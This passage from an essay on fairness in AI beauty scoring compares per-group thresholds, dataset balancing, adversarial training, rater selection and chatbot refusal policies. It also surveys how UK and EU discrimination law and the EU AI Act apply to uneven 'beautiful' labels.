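The label rates are now equal, at 30%, but everyone in group B who gets the label has lighter skin. The developer could add a lower cut-off for darker skin, then others for age and gender. Seven races, three skin tones, two genders and four age bands would require 168 cut-offs, and a person with a scar or a wide nose may still never get the label.

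To apply these cut-offs, the app must decide each person's race from a photograph. The person in group A who scored 3.8 gains a label if the app mistakes them for a member of B, and the two people in B who scored 3.9 and 3.7 lose theirs if it mistakes them for members of A. The groups most likely to be misclassified are often the ones the remedy is meant to help. Nineteen of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed knew that others had misrepresented them, usually by getting their race or gender wrong. Sorting faces by race also treats race as something natural that a camera can detect, which is the harm Katzman and colleagues call reifying.

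They also object that forcing tags to be applied equally across groups can amount to denying that belonging to a group affects people's lives. This objection is stronger for tags about work or poverty than for "beautiful". It still has some force when a researcher uses a beauty model to document how strongly raters prefer light skin, because equalised scores would hide the prejudice.

### Training the model to ignore group

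A developer can deal with group membership during training to avoid having to classify users. The simplest method is to balance the pictures. Yang and colleagues had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 ImageNet pictures, and found that on average only 6.2% of the skin-colour labels in a category were "dark". They proposed a web tool that balances a category by leaving out some pictures from the larger groups. They chose not to publish the labels for individual pictures, because a mistake could distress the person shown, and accepted that outsiders could not then measure a model's errors for each group.

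Including equal numbers of faces from each group doesn't equalise how often each group is called beautiful. If raters call 30% of group A and 15% of group B beautiful, removing half of A's pictures at random leaves both rates unchanged. Balancing an image generator's training pictures would help more. In the earlier example of a generator prompted for "a beautiful person", equal numbers of white and Black people would cut the share of white faces it produces from 89% to 67%.

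Adversarial training works on the model itself. In FairViT-GAN, the beauty scorer that Boukhari designed, one part of the network turns a face into a list of numbers, called features, and a second part predicts the beauty score from them. A third part, the adversary, tries to tell from the same features whether the person is Asian or Caucasian. The first part learns to minimise

L(beauty) − λ × L(group)

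where L(beauty) is the error in the score, L(group) is the adversary's error, and λ, set at 0.5, controls how much the second term counts. Because of the minus sign, the network does better when the adversary does worse, so it learns features that are useful for predicting beauty but say little about ethnicity. The developer needs ethnicity labels for training, but an app that uses the finished model doesn't have to classify anyone.

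If the features contained no trace of ethnicity, the scores would satisfy distributional parity. However, Boukhari reports the typical size of the model's errors on SCUT-FBP5500, in points on the five-point scale, and not the average scores or label rates for the two groups.

| | Without the adversary | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, Asian faces | 0.222 | 0.211 |
| Typical error, Caucasian faces | 0.257 | 0.217 |
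| Gap between the errors | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Adversary's accuracy | 91.5% | 52.1% |

Boukhari describes the smaller gap as an 82.9% reduction in bias, and treats the adversary's 52.1% accuracy at predicting ethnicity as close to random guessing between two groups. But 4,000 of the dataset's 5,500 faces are Asian, so always guessing "Asian" would be right about 73% of the time. The adversary may simply be weak, and a better classifier might still be able to predict ethnicity from the features. A fairer test would freeze the features, train several new classifiers on them, and check whether any beats 73%.

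The paper's numbers also appear to contain errors. The model's overall typical error, 0.209, is lower than its error for either group, which is impossible if all three figures come from the same faces. Boukhari also tested three simpler versions of the model, and all nine of their accuracy figures match those listed for three rival methods to the fourth decimal place. FairViT-GAN is therefore poor evidence that adversarial training works for beauty scores, though it illustrates well how the method works.

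Even a perfect version would remove only the differences between the two ethnic groups in its training data. It could still give lower ratings to old or scarred faces in both groups.

### Different raters

All these methods adjust a model after people with particular tastes have rated the faces. A developer could instead choose different raters. Suppose raters from group A give A's faces an average of 3.4 and B's faces 3.0, while raters from group B give A's faces 3.2 and B's faces 3.3.

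| Share of raters from group A | Average for A's faces | Average for B's faces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.36 | 3.06 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 3.30 | 3.15 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |

A more even panel of raters halves the gap here, but no mix of raters is neutral. A developer could match the panel to the national population, the app's users or the world population, and each choice would produce a different gap. The method also works only if the groups rate faces differently. If raters in group B have learned the same preference for light skin as everyone else, recruiting more of them won't reduce the gap.

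The disparities that remained with the MEBeauty data are discouraging, but they don't clearly show whether changing the raters would help, because the faces were varied but the raters may not have been.

Reporting scores by rater group would at least show users whose ratings a score reflects. An app might tell a user that young raters in Guangzhou gave similar faces 3.1 and raters in Lagos gave them 3.6. This requires many raters. Individuals in SCUT-FBP5500 typically differed from the average by about 0.65 points, so if 60 raters were split into six groups of ten, each group's average for one face would have a margin of error of about ±0.4. Cutting that to ±0.1 would take some 160 raters per group, or nearly 1,000 per face across the six groups. Users might also read "raters in Lagos" as a statement about what Nigerians like, when much of the variation in taste is between individuals.

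Boukhari suggests going further by using a few of a user's ratings to adapt the model to that user. A personal score reflects one user's taste rather than a standard for everyone, so it is less insulting to people who score badly. But if a user prefers light skin, the model will reproduce that preference, and its scores will appear to confirm it.

### When a chatbot should decline

Users lose very little when a chatbot refuses to rank whole populations by beauty. Nobody needs to know whether Germans are better-looking than Brazilians, and a one-word answer places one people above another without evidence. The chatbot can still explain that tastes differ, or report a survey and say who answered it. It should treat questions about who is "more beautiful" and who is "uglier" alike, since an answer to either implies an answer to the other. Developers could check this by asking about each pair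 of countries in both wordings.

The case for refusal is weaker when people ask about their own photo, since users mostly appreciate ChatGPT's honesty, according to Republic World's *AI Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025). A blanket refusal would also deprive blind users of a "mirror" they have chosen to use. Declining to give a number but still commenting on a haircut or an outfit seems a reasonable compromise. The argument for declining is much stronger with children, who may take a 4 out of 10 very hard.

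Refusal rules can be narrow. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a safety report, says that the company trained the model to refuse requests to infer a speaker's attractiveness from their voice, because a voice doesn't reveal it. As with Google's gender labels, the objection is to guessing without evidence, so it doesn't apply once a user uploads a photograph. Refusal also leaves the model's associations in place, and they can resurface when a user asks for a story with a beautiful heroine and the chatbot chooses where she comes from.

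### What the law covers

Discrimination law mostly concerns how employers, landlords, shops and similar bodies treat people, and leaving the label "beautiful" off someone's photo does not deny them a job or a flat. Courts have sometimes found discrimination without an identified victim. In the Feryn case of 2008, the EU's Court of Justice held that a Belgian firm had discriminated when a director said publicly that it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, although no rejected applicant had come forward. But the court was concerned that such statements deter people from applying for work, which a label on a holiday photo does not do.

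Britain's Equality Act 2010 offers slightly better grounds for a legal claim. It forbids a service provider to discriminate by subjecting a customer to "any other detriment", and in an employment case, Shamoon (2003), the House of Lords held that a detriment need not be physical or economic. A Black customer could argue that an app subjects them to such a detriment if it rarely labels their own portraits beautiful. That argument would be novel, and it would not help people whose pictures are labelled but who have never used the app.

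The EU's AI Act of 2024 has no rule against uneven praise. Its ban on social scoring applies only when a score leads to unfavourable treatment. Its strict requirements for high-risk systems cover listed uses such as recruitment, so they would apply to a system that screened job applicants by beauty score but not to an ordinary photo tagger.

The Act affects the choice of remedy because it bans systems that use biometric data, such as measurements of a face, to infer an individual's race. It makes an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets, so a developer could probably label training faces by race for adversarial training or an audit. An app that assigned a race to each person it photographed, in order to pick the right cut-off, might break the ban unless the developer could show that the sorting was a minor and technically necessary part of another service.
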